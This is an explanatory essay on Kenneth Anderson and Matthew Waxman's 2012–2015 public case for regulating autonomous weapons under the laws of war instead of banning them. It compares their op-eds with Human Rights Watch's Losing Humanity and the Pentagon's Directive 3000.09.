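# Kenneth Anderson's public case against a ban on killer robots

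## Who Anderson is, what he was answering and where he wrote

Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University in Washington, argued that governments should regulate autonomous weapons under the existing laws of war rather than ban them. The laws of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, are the rules on how armies may fight once a war is under way. Anderson made his case in blog posts, magazine articles and one Wall Street Journal op-ed, most of them published from 2012 to 2015. He wrote most of these pieces with Matthew Waxman, a Columbia Law School professor who had earlier held senior policy posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council.

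They were writing against a proposed treaty. Human Rights Watch, and from April 2013 a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted states to forbid the development, production and use of these weapons before anyone had fielded them. Both sides called this a preemptive ban.

Anderson had once run the arms division of Human Rights Watch, the organisation he was now arguing with. He took that job in 1991, according to the Carnegie Council's profile, *Kenneth Anderson*, and joined American University's law faculty in 1996. He teaches business law as well as the law of war. During the dispute he was also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning policy institute at Stanford. His first essay on the subject with Waxman grew out of a Hoover task force on national security and law.

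Anderson wrote for three blogs. Lawfare covers national security and law, and he was its book review editor. Opinio Juris is for international lawyers. The Volokh Conspiracy, a group blog run mostly by law professors, covers a much wider range of subjects. Anderson's *Author Archive* there includes posts on killer robots, a Supreme Court ruling, anti-whaling activists and a hobby drone armed with a paintball gun.

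### The terms of the argument

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Anderson used this definition, which is in substance the Defense Department's from 2012.

People in the field classify weapons by the human's role in "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A weapon with a human in the loop, such as the armed drones of the time, cannot fire until a person orders it to. A weapon with a human on the loop picks its targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can call it off. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. Supervision on the loop can amount to almost nothing. *Losing Humanity*, the November 2012 Human Rights Watch report that set off the public dispute, cites the writer Peter W. Singer's example of C-RAM, an American gun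 system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to Singer, the operator has half a second to overrule the machine, and few operators are willing to.

Most of the legal argument concerns two rules. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander has to make that judgement before the attack, and there is no common unit for comparing the two. Anderson acknowledged this difficulty in 2009, three years before the dispute began. In an Opinio Juris post, *“Guilty Robots” in NYT Magazine Ideas 2009 Issue*, he wrote that people had not worked out, even in concept, how to weigh military necessity against harm to civilians. He later gave the example of a defensive system that destroys an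 incoming missile, which raises the question of whether the risk to civilians from falling debris is excessive.

A weapons review is a state's legal check of a new weapon before fielding it. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. The United States has not joined but conducts them anyway. How much a review catches depends on what counts as a new weapon. In a telling example from Human Rights Watch, US military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review the Predator drone when it first carried Hellfire missiles, because the drone and the missile had each passed a separate review.

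### Two documents in one week

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic on 19 November 2012. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 two days later. Anderson kept returning to both documents in his posts on the subject because he thought they represented the two available policies.

Human Rights Watch was writing about fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist but which some experts expected within 20 to 30 years. It held that such weapons could never comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality, that they would lack human compassion, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for unlawful harm they caused. It therefore asked all states to prohibit their development, production and use by treaty, to pass national laws to the same effect, and to review any technology or component that could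 lead to such a weapon from the start of its development.

The word "development" in Human Rights Watch's call for a ban bothered Anderson most. In a December 2012 post on the Volokh Conspiracy, he complained that the organisation had left it unclear whether its reviews, and so perhaps its ban, would cover robotics outside weapons programmes. He was partly right. Human Rights Watch did want states to look at relevant technology "even if not yet weaponized", but it also wrote that it did not aim to block all work in robotics. In an April 2013 post, Anderson reported that people at Human Rights Watch were telling him in conversation that they did not want the call for a ban on development read in extreme ways. He answered that they should put the limits in writing. Two days later, Human Rights Watch published its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), with a footnote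 stating that a ban on developing fully autonomous weapons would not ban the development of all fully autonomous robotics technology. The footnote did not settle how an inspector in a laboratory would tell one from the other.

The Pentagon's document was a set of instructions to its own staff. In the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the governing standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three classes of weapon could go through the ordinary approval process:

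- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, with any kind of force;
- weapons that choose targets under human supervision, for defending manned bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, so long as the weapon does not select humans as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

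Anything else needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. They had to be satisfied about testing, safeguards against loss of control, operator training and a legal review. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive all of these requirements except the legal review. The directive would lapse after ten years unless the Department renewed it.

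Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon used different words for overlapping things, which caused a good deal of confusion:

| Who does what | Human Rights Watch's term | Defense Department's term |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses the target | Human-in-the-loop weapon | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| The weapon chooses, and a person can stop it | Human-on-the-loop weapon; also "fully autonomous" if the supervision is too slight to matter | Human-supervised autonomous weapon system |
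| The weapon chooses, and no person takes part | Human-out-of-the-loop weapon; "fully autonomous" | Autonomous weapon system |

The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" is broader than "fully autonomous weapon", the term Human Rights Watch used for what it wanted to ban. The Pentagon's term covers every supervised weapon that can choose its own targets, while Human Rights Watch's covers supervised weapons only if the supervision is a formality. The Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships against missiles since 1980, illustrates the difference. Human Rights Watch likened weapons of this sort to the Pentagon's supervised autonomous systems. But it classed them as merely "automatic", because they run through a fixed sequence in a structured setting, and left them out of its proposed ban.

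The Pentagon asked whether engineers had designed a weapon so that its operator could intervene in time, while Human Rights Watch asked whether the operator could do so in practice. Human Rights Watch suspected that one person with a laptop could not do so for a swarm of aircraft. The Pentagon might therefore classify a swarm as a supervised system while the campaign considered it a killer robot. Anderson and Waxman later emphasized this problem when they argued that no treaty could draw a clear line.

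Each side also read the directive in a way that supported its own position. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium" with loopholes. Anderson saw an extension of the existing weapons review, now starting at the first stages of research. His description is closer to the text, which bans no class of weapon and lists the signatures officials need. Still, having to get three signatures from the top of the Pentagon, twice, is a real obstacle, and Human Rights Watch could fairly point out that the Department had imposed it on exactly the weapons the group feared. Neither side much trusted the word "appropriate". Anderson thought it might be sensible flexibility across many kinds of system or a "weasel-word". Human Rights Watch wondered whether one operator overseeing a dozen weapons would satisfy it.

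### The short pieces, in order

The three blogs carried most of the argument, and the two general-interest publications came late:

- 26 April 2012, Lawfare, with Waxman. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, announced a 6,000-word essay of the same name. The essay was for the general policy readers of the magazine Policy Review, which ran it in its December–January issue without footnotes. Academics got a footnoted version online straight away.
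- 26 November 2012, Lawfare, with Waxman. This was their reply to *Losing Humanity*, a week after it came out: *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*. Anderson alone posted a notice of it for the international lawyers at Opinio Juris the same day.
- 5 December 2012, Lawfare, with Waxman. In *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems* they printed Human Rights Watch's answer in full, with a paragraph of their own on top.
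- 11 December 2012, Lawfare, Anderson alone. Anderson (2012), in *Readings*, gave students and newcomers an annotated list of sources, which he kept adding to until February 2013.
- December 2012, the Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson alone. The post comparing the two November documents has no date, but it mentions the Lawfare list, which puts it around the middle of the month. He stressed that he was not speaking for Waxman.
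- 13 April 2013, the Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson alone. This long post went up ten days before the campaign's launch in London. It attacked the case for a ban at length and announced a new essay from the Hoover Institution, about 12,000 words and again for general readers.
- Spring 2013, Lawfare, with Waxman. Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* was a reply to Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who had proposed a moratorium. It probably dates from early May, since it places Heyns's report in the previous week and the Associated Press covered the report on 2 May.
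- 17 October 2013, The New Republic, with Waxman. *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.* put the case to the readers of a liberal political magazine.
- 4 November 2013, The Wall Street Journal, with Waxman. "Killer Robots and the Laws of War", which the Hoover Institution reposted, had gone online the evening before or earlier that day: the bibliography in CNAS's *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, from a Washington defence think tank, gives 3 November.
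- 3 August and 17 September 2014, Lawfare. These were notices of academic papers, one by Anderson alone on the work of the military lawyer Geoffrey Corn, and one with Waxman on an article they had written with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department.
- 6 November 2015, Lawfare, with Waxman. *Similar Ethical Dilemmas for Autonomous Weapon Systems and Autonomous Self-Driving Cars* compared the choices facing weapon designers with those facing carmakers.

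That post was the last of the short pieces, but Anderson kept writing on the subject for academic readers. In a brief law journal paper, Anderson (2017) asked why anyone should hurry to write a treaty on autonomous weapons, which he still called hypothetical, when states showed so little interest in one on cyber-weapons, which they were already using.

Anderson's reading list gives some idea of how fairly he treated the other side. He included a Guardian article by Noel Sharkey, the British computer scientist who had pressed for a ban for years, and recommended it to teachers as short, eloquent and readable, while warning that it gave one side. The list as a whole was less balanced. Four of its eleven entries came from Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, lawyers at the US Naval War College who defended the legality of autonomous weapons, and only two argued outright for a ban.

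### Which came first, openness or the ban

In *Killer Robots and the Laws of War in Monday's Wall Street Journal* (2013), published the day the op-ed appeared, Anderson and Waxman recalled that they had started before there was any campaign, by urging the Defense Department to be more open about the legal standards it applied to increasingly automated weapons. Once the campaign began, they "pivoted" to explaining why a ban was a mistake. They dated the campaign's start to *Losing Humanity* rather than the London launch.

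In April 2012 Anderson and Waxman told the United States to resist its habit of secrecy about military technology. They argued that if Washington kept quiet, international expectations would settle around the views of others, either those who wanted unrealistic prohibitions or those who wanted hardly any rules.

The same post had already dismissed ambitious treaties as unworkable and predicted that an outright ban would do about as well as the old prohibitions on aerial bombardment and submarine warfare, so "pivoted" slightly overstates the change. The idea of a ban also had a real advocate by then. The British group Article 36, named after the rule on weapons reviews, had published a call to ban autonomous armed robots that March. After *Losing Humanity*, the ban became a larger part of the argument. In the first essay it was a side issue, behind advice to the Pentagon on how to review its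 weapons. By April 2013 it was in the subtitle of the Hoover essay, *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*.

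## The Wall Street Journal op-ed and how it addressed general readers

Few Americans were following the dispute over autonomous weapons in 2013. It was livelier in Europe and at the UN, as Anderson remarked two days after the op-ed in Opinio Juris' *Autonomous Weapons and a Campaign for a Treaty Ban* (2013). So he and Waxman opened the op-ed with that weekend's news. On Friday 1 November, an American drone had killed Hakimullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, while Pakistan was preparing for peace talks with the group. Pakistan's interior minister accused the United States of murdering the hope of peace in the region. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had also just challenged the legality of drone strikes.

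In the text that the Hoover Institution reposted, Anderson and Waxman attributed these protests to "a general unease" about computerized warfare. They then turned to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which they described as looking well beyond today's drones. This order helps newcomers, who can picture a drone and then imagine it without its pilot. But the connection is a stretch, because the minister was angry about a killing that people had ordered and about its timing, not about computers.

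### The rest of the op-ed, in order

Early on, the op-ed acknowledges that weapons like these sound like something from a dystopian film, and that some people would understandably think a ban the safest policy. It responds to that worry by calling a ban "unnecessary and dangerous".

Anderson and Waxman then give two examples that newspaper readers may have heard of. Aegis, the US Navy's automated air defence system, dates from the 1970s and can handle several incoming missiles at once. Israel's Iron Dome also responds to threats faster than people can. Anderson and Waxman call such weapons "near-autonomous" and point out that armies use them against other machines. They do not mention that Human Rights Watch had excluded such automatic defences from its proposed ban. Anyone who knew the campaign only from the op-ed could easily think it wanted to ban the systems that protect ships from missiles.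 The op-ed also doesn't define an autonomous weapon, so readers have to infer the meaning from these examples.

Anderson and Waxman predict that control will shift gradually from humans to machines. The human role will go from full command to partial command, "to oversight and so on". This is probably the most useful passage in the piece for someone whose idea of the subject comes from films. But "and so on" includes the step after oversight, which is the one the campaign most wanted to forbid. Anderson and Waxman call the whole evolution "inevitable" because sensors and software will improve, states will want to protect their soldiers, and civilian machines will prove safer than people at jobs such as driving and surgery.

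Anderson and Waxman only now describe the critics' views, in one paragraph. They write that critics believe artificial intelligence will never be able to meet the requirements of international law, that nobody should delegate decisions to kill to machines, and that the weapons may behave in unpredictable and ruthless ways. The summary is fair, but its position puts the critics at a disadvantage. Anderson and Waxman have just told the reader that the process cannot be stopped when they introduce the critics as people who think governments must "stop this process".

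The op-ed's next four paragraphs make the case against a ban. The states most likely to abuse the weapons would ignore a treaty, and the technology would spread anyway. Drafters would struggle to define what was banned, because the same system might work with or without effective human control. A ban could also lead to more civilian deaths, since people in battle make mistakes out of anger, panic and fatigue, and machines might make fewer.

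After "That said", the op-ed turns to regulation, which gives readers angry about drones a policy to support. Anderson and Waxman want a careful legal review at each step towards automation, and high American standards for design and use. They write that early secrecy made the American drone programme hard to defend, and that Washington should not repeat the mistake. They had given the Pentagon the same advice in 2012, and the op-ed adds a familiar example. Last, they ask the United States to work out common standards with allies, and cite Britain, which opposed a ban but favoured shared rules.

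### What changed from the New Republic piece

Much of this had appeared 18 days earlier in The New Republic. The verdict "unnecessary and dangerous" is there, and so are the slide from command to oversight, the cars and the surgery, the British example and the complaint that banning research would be "especially pernicious". The two pieces are also about the same length. That makes the changes easy to see, and several of them matter:

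| Subject | The New Republic, 17 October 2013 | The Wall Street Journal, 4 November 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Imagines armed drones that pick some targets themselves; says deployment is "far off" | The killing of Mehsud and anger at drone strikes |
| Definition | Quotes the Pentagon's | None |
| Existing weapons | Unnamed defensive systems on ships | Aegis and Iron Dome, by name |
| Drafting and enforcing a ban | "not as easy" as its proponents assume | "nearly impossible" |
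| Fewer civilian deaths | "quite possible", "at least in some contexts" | Machines "may reduce risks to civilians" |
| Record of artificial intelligence | Believers have "at times overpromised" | No mention |
| Openness | The US should discuss its reviews publicly | The same advice, with the drone programme as a warning |

The row on drafting and enforcement shows the largest change in strength. Within three weeks, "not as easy" became "nearly impossible", and the only new support was the remark that the same system might run with or without human control. An editor may have preferred the blunter phrase to save space. But the softer phrase had left open the possibility that a treaty would be difficult and still worth attempting.

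Anderson and Waxman also cut their best explanation of why a ban would be dangerous as well as useless. In The New Republic they had argued that if a treaty stopped law-abiding states from even researching the technology, those states would have no autonomous defences against the countries that cheated. In the Journal they still say that some countries would cheat, but they leave readers to work out what that would mean for everyone else. The omission is odd, because the newspaper's readers would presumably have cared about this point.

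The Journal op-ed dropped the line about overpromising, and with it a real concession. The New Republic piece had set the past failures of artificial intelligence beside the known failings of soldiers, but the op-ed kept only the soldiers' failings. It also left out the more than 270 computing scientists who had just signed a letter calling for a ban, whom the New Republic piece mentions in its second paragraph. Anderson had acknowledged in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems Won't Solve the Problems* (2013) that one could share the scientists' general concerns about humanity and accountability in war without wanting a ban. The op-ed mentioned only a coalition of non-governmental organisations, so Journal readers would not have learned from it that people who built computer systems for a living were also worried.

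The Journal op-ed left out two remarks from the New Republic version, which made it more polite. The earlier piece had dismissed "the cartoonish 'killer robots' of the ban campaign" and said that the United States had never been interested in robot soldiers chasing down human enemies. The Journal's headline uses "Killer Robots", but in the text the phrase appears only in the campaign's name. The New Republic piece ran under the headline "Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.", and when Anderson recommended it, he had to explain that it was about war and not about domestic drones.

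### How sure they were, and how they talked elsewhere

Anderson and Waxman used the word "inevitable" for specialist readers as well as for a mass audience. It appears in The New Republic, and the abstract of their first joint essay opens with the prediction that lethal autonomous machines "will inevitably enter the future battlefield". *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, their spring 2013 Hoover essay, uses the stronger phrase "frankly inevitable" but adds that they did not mean this as "a veiled threat". The Journal op-ed makes the prediction without that disclaimer.

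Anderson and Waxman toned down their doubt about the machines in the op-ed. In their November 2012 critique of Human Rights Watch on Lawfare, they had called themselves "pretty agnostic" on whether computers could ever satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality. That doubt is consistent with thinking automation inevitable, since armies could be certain to automate and still end up with machines that are not good enough. But the only uncertainty they admit in the op-ed is that nobody can say "how much" automation might reduce the harm of war. They also leave out a point Anderson had accepted on his own blog, that some systems might never be lawful to use anywhere, though it would have reassured newspaper readers.

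The tone differs even more. In his long April 2013 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson repeated a friend's joke that somebody must have given Human Rights Watch a palantir, the seeing-stone from *The Lord of the Rings*. He called its claim to know what machines would never do "patently absurd" and placed its vision of the future between a Philip K. Dick novel and *Terminator*. Yet he named the people he disagreed with and was generous to most of them. He found the philosopher Peter Asaro's reading of the Geneva Conventions thoughtful and creative, though unpersuasive, and described Noel Sharkey as a friendly opponent. Even in his first short notice of *Losing Humanity* there, where he called the report's demands confused, he said that he and Waxman took Sharkey's work very seriously.

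His joint posts with Waxman were calmer. In *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (2012), Benjamin Wittes, Lawfare's editor, called their critique "very temperate" and said he opposed Human Rights Watch's position more fervently than they did. In their reply to Christof Heyns on Lawfare, they said his UN report presented the other side better than most ban advocates did. Opponents could also answer on the site. Anderson and Waxman published a response from Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch, who began by hoping that neither of them was a cyborg sent from the future.

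The Journal op-ed has none of this give and take. It contains no jokes or insults and mentions no individual critic, even to give credit. It also uses milder language about duty. In the Lawfare post announcing the op-ed that morning, Anderson and Waxman wrote of a "moral obligation" to try to develop technologies that might make weapons more precise, whereas in the op-ed they wrote only that it would be "wrong not to pursue such gains".

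### Objections the op-ed does not answer

Anderson and Waxman give the critics' moral view one sentence and do not discuss it again. Their passage on anger, panic and fatigue comes closest to a reply, but it concerns results. Someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person will still think so however few mistakes the machine makes. They close by denying the objection, stating that autonomous weapons "are not inherently unlawful or unethical", but give no reason.

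Anderson could have fitted a one-sentence reason into the op-ed. In his April post, he had argued that the basic moral question is whether whatever does the targeting can comply with the laws of war, and that it makes no moral difference whether this is a human or a machine.

This moral objection was too well known for a short piece to pass over safely. Two weeks before the op-ed, the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams had made it central to the campaign's event in New York, saying in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Start International Talks on Killer Robots* (2013) that governments should "never relinquish human control" of decisions to attack. The Journal itself had published the moral case that March. Robert Latiff, a retired major general, and Patrick McCloskey wrote in the Wall Street Journal's *With Drone Warfare, America Approaches The Robo-Rubicon* (2013) that budget cuts were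 making autonomy "almost fiscally inevitable". They agreed with Anderson about where things were heading but thought it appalling. In a passage that The Glittering Eye's *The Three Laws* reproduced, they argued that giving robots the power to kill reduces human beings to things with no more intrinsic value than any object. The blogger who quoted them thought they had not gone far enough and called the development of such weapons a war crime.

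The op-ed doesn't mention criminal responsibility, though Anderson and Waxman knew Human Rights Watch's argument about it well. A year earlier on Lawfare, they had replied that prosecuting individuals is important but only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war. The op-ed also leaves out their earlier answer to the worry that leaders would go to war more readily if no soldiers of their own were at risk.

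The campaign treated responsibility as a major issue. The same month, Human Rights Watch and IHRC, the Harvard clinic that co-wrote *Losing Humanity*, published a memorandum to diplomats called *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). It gave the "accountability gap" as one of four reasons for a new treaty. Another was the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case. As evidence of the public conscience, the memorandum cited a June 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans. Of those with an opinion, 68 percent opposed the move towards fully autonomous weapons. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 percent did, which is awkward for an argument that rests partly on protecting soldiers.

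Lack of space explains only some of these gaps, since most of the op-ed's first two paragraphs are about strikes that no autonomous weapon had carried out.

### Who picked it up

Anderson and Waxman had tried out their case on a group of national security journalists at the Hoover Institution on 25 October, before the op-ed ran. Wittes (2013), in *Matt and Ken Speak at Hoover on Autonomous Weapons*, released the recording as a podcast two days after the op-ed. He had to edit it, partly because some of the journalists did not want their remarks made public. A notice in The New Republic's *Jack Goldsmith* also directed readers to the recording, though it recommended a session on leaks as the most entertaining of the day. RealClearPolitics, a site that gathers political commentary, carried a free copy of the op-ed.

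The nearest thing to a direct reply was *Stopping killer robots* (Gubrud, 2014), which the physicist Mark Gubrud published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in January 2014. He urged opponents of the weapons to stress the danger to world peace as well as the offence to humanity. He quoted the op-ed's line about the human role shrinking from full command to oversight, and asked how people could stay in control of machines that acted with superhuman speed and perhaps superhuman intelligence. Anderson and Waxman had meant that line about gradual change to reassure readers, but Gubrud read it as a description of how people would lose control. Payne (2014), in *Stopping killer robots*, highlighted the exchange for readers of the robotics site Robohub.

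In May 2014, Human Rights Watch and IHRC published *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots*, which set out to rebut 12 claims by critics of a ban. It quoted Anderson and Waxman under at least five of them, drawing on their longer work, the Hoover essay and the 2012 Lawfare critique, rather than the op-ed.

That July the Journal ran another op-ed against a ban, Erik Schechter's "In Defense of Killer Robots". Schechter described the objections in more detail than Anderson and Waxman had. In the extract that appeared in Hot Air's *In defense of killer robots* (2014), he acknowledged that soldiers and robots would not react in the same way to an armed child of 12. He called such arguments powerful, then asked why nobody should test them before ruling out the technology. This op-ed did draw a point-by-point rebuttal, on HuffPost. Its author complained that Schechter was repeating familiar positions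 and wrongly treated the "ethical governor", software meant to stop a robot from firing unlawfully, as a working solution.

The fullest popular use of Anderson and Waxman's case came in 2015, in the libertarian magazine Reason. Ronald Bailey's *Let Slip the Robots of War* listed four arguments for a ban and drew on the two professors to answer all of them. Bailey quoted nothing from the op-ed. His first quotation, on the risk of failing to develop more precise weapons, is from the abstract of the Hoover essay, which International Law Reporter's *Anderson & Waxman* (2013) had reprinted. He therefore had material that the Journal's readers had lacked. On the moral objection, he quoted the professors' view that what matters is consistent behaviour "to a specified level of performance". On responsibility, he reported their point that the law has traditionally held each side in a war collectively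 responsible for obeying the rules.

Bailey was also much surer than they were. Anderson had written on his blog that a machine without emotions "might" be programmed to sacrifice itself to spare civilians, whereas Bailey wrote that the robots "would refrain from firing in uncertain situations".

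## Whether a ban could work, and the regulation he proposed instead

The Journal op-ed called a ban "nearly impossible" to draft and enforce, but spent only a few lines on the point. The earlier pieces explain why, beginning with the example of a fighter aircraft.

In 2012 Anderson and Waxman described how air forces might automate an aircraft's weapons without having planned to. They first automate the flying, because enemy aircraft are becoming more automated too. Eventually the plane manoeuvres faster than any pilot could. A person who still has to fire the weapons is then the slowest part of the system, so engineers automate the weapons as well. "We didn't start out intending to automate the weapons", Anderson wrote. In their Hoover essay of spring 2013, he and Waxman added that fighters also attack targets on the ground, so automation designed for air combat may spread to bombing.

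That last step is the least convincing, and it matters most because the civilians are on the ground. A pilot fighting an automated aircraft has no time to approve each shot, but somebody bombing a supply depot usually does. An air force could let the computer fire at other aircraft and still require a person to approve strikes on the ground. The Pentagon's 2012 directive already made a similar distinction for supervised defensive weapons.

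The Hoover essay's second example is a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first the robot looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, it attacks unless the operator vetoes it. A later version fires by itself and requests permission only when it predicts civilian harm above a set level. Anderson and Waxman added that enemies can jam or hack the link between operator and robot, and that designers might respond by removing the link.

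The war in Ukraine has largely confirmed the point about jamming. Drone makers there now use software that locks on to a target the operator has picked and steers the drone over the last stretch after the signal drops. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this is still a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose the target. Journalists use the terms less consistently. On the same day in November 2026, Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) mentioned alarm at the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, while NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described the drones in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans remotely in control "for now". Anderson had expected the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to blur in this way.

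### Whether anyone could draw the line

Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch answered the argument in a December 2012 reply that Anderson and Waxman published on Lawfare. He accepted that the technology would probably advance bit by bit, but denied that this made the line impossible to find. He was sure that the US military and others understood the difference between a person making a life-or-death decision and a machine making it.

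The example of the infantry robot supports Anderson, but the stages he and Waxman describe are easy to tell apart. The biggest change comes when the robot no longer needs human approval to act and can proceed unless a human objects. A treaty could specify that point.

Checking compliance is much harder. As the op-ed noted, the same system might run with or without a person in effective control. In their spring 2013 post on Lawfare, Anderson and Waxman said the difficulty lay in the practical relations between people and machines, not in the formal definition. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to establish whether an operator's approval was more than a formality.

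In a comment on Anderson's December 2012 Opinio Juris post, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Regulation*, the physicist Mark Gubrud asked whether opponents of a red line would draw one at any point short of handing all command to some future supercomputer. Anderson and Waxman would have said that the law should test what a weapon can do in a given place, however small the human role. That answer is coherent, but it sets no minimum for human involvement.

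Anderson and Waxman's other drafting objection, made in their critique of *Losing Humanity*, was that the core technologies of autonomous weapons are fundamentally the same as those in many civilian machines. They also argued that weapons would be so interwoven with the rest of a system that nobody could separate what was prohibited from what was not. Malinowski replied that states had banned blinding lasers even though these also share their technology with acceptable civilian products.

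His precedent is good up to a point. States adopted the laser ban in 1995 as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. They avoided the problem of shared technology by banning only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which left rangefinders and other military lasers unaffected. But the protocol forbids the use and transfer of these weapons, not their development. It therefore supports a ban on using autonomous weapons much better than a ban on developing them, and Anderson objected most to the ban on development. The Hoover essay also gives national reviews some of the credit, noting that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding laser weapons in the 1990s.

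### Missile defence

A day later, Malinowski narrowed the proposed ban in a second reply, which Wittes (2012) published with a rejoinder in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems*. Wittes had suggested that a ban might rule out a future version of Iron Dome. Malinowski answered that Human Rights Watch had not argued for banning automated systems that fire on unmanned objects such as incoming missiles. He wrote that the debate was about whether robots should decide to launch attacks that kill people.

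Wittes welcomed this but thought it would surprise readers of the report. *Losing Humanity* had discussed Iron Dome as one of the automatic defences, called such defences "one step on the road to autonomy", and asked for further study of them. Its recommendation also covered weapons under nominal supervision, which sounds a lot like the C-RAM gun. But the recommendation was about the choice to use lethal force, so Malinowski's reading fits the text better than Wittes allowed.

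All this took place on Anderson and Waxman's own blog 11 months before the op-ed, so they could not fairly use Iron Dome as an example of what would be lost under a ban.

Aegis is a harder case for the campaign because it can shoot down crewed aircraft as well as missiles, and Malinowski's exemption covered only unmanned objects. A treaty would have to settle whether a ship under mass attack may fire automatically at a crewed bomber. The op-ed did not raise this, though it is a real drafting problem.

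### Who would obey

Even if drafters solved these problems, Anderson and Waxman expected the wrong countries to sign. Lawfare's *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in which Waxman announced the Hoover essay, quotes the essay's conclusion that a global ban would not stop the states whose possession of the weapons would be most dangerous.

The essay's historical examples only partly support that conclusion. Anderson and Waxman wrote that when a weapon gives one side a great advantage, others tend to adopt it, which is why the old prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft wore away. But they credited the ban on poison gas with "very considerable effectiveness" over the twentieth century, and acknowledged that many considered the 1997 landmine treaty a success, though they called it an exception.

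Whether a ban could work depends on which of these precedents autonomous weapons resemble. Gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks, while faster reactions help almost any force, which suggests that autonomous weapons are more like submarines. The landmine treaty has also become a weaker precedent, because Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave it in 2025 out of fear of Russia.

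Malinowski's best argument for a ban was that autonomous weapons would give tyrants an army that never refuses an order, which no ruler has had before. Even the worst dictator, he wrote, has to consider that his troops may rebel or fail to do their duty.

Anderson and Waxman replied with the example of Bashar al-Assad, whom Washington was then warning not to use chemical weapons against Syria's rebels. They doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention was restraining him, since it had not stopped him from acquiring the weapons, or that his commanders' consciences were. They thought that he did not need sophisticated robots to kill civilians, and that only "a strong combination of power and principles" would stop him.

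Later events in Syria complicated the arguments on both sides. Syria had not joined the convention when they wrote, and American warnings did not prevent a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013 that killed hundreds of people. That September, Assad joined the convention under threat of American strikes, in a deal brokered by Russia. Inspectors then oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later found that his forces had used sarin again in 2017, and chlorine on several occasions. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, so the case also illustrates how a ban is weakened when weapons share technology with civilian industry.

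Neither a treaty alone nor threats alone restrained Assad. His arsenal shrank most when the United States and Russia used the treaty's mechanisms to carry out a deal. Anderson and Waxman had partly acknowledged this in 2012, when they wrote that international law probably gave outsiders an important basis for acting against him. That is a reason to have a treaty even though some governments will break it.

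Their reply also missed Malinowski's point that soldiers might disobey a ruler and so limit his power. That check was real for Assad, who fell in December 2024 after much of his army stopped fighting, though this doesn't show that a ban would have kept him from getting autonomous weapons.

### The moratorium

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, proposed a milder measure than a ban. States would declare national moratoria on aspects of these weapons while a high-level panel worked out a policy for the international community. Anderson and Waxman answered on Lawfare that a moratorium shared many of a permanent ban's difficulties. They argued that it too would have to specify when a weapon became autonomous rather than just highly automated. It would also attract the states with the least invested in the technology rather than those with the most, and the most worrying actors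 would defect.

These points apply about equally to a moratorium and a ban. But their objection that a ban would give up the technology's possible benefits is much weaker against a moratorium, which governments can end if the machines turn out well. They did not discuss this difference in the post.

They also opposed giving the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights a leading role. They argued that the states building the weapons would pay more attention to the existing law of armed conflict than to standards from a UN human rights body.

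### What they wanted instead

The alternative begins with national weapons reviews, and the Hoover essay explains the rules reviewers would apply. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific target, or if by its nature it causes unnecessary suffering. Autonomy alone breaks neither rule. Reviewers must then ask where and how an army may use the weapon under the rules of distinction and proportionality. The same weapon might be lawful against submarines at sea, where there are few civilians, but unlawful in a city.

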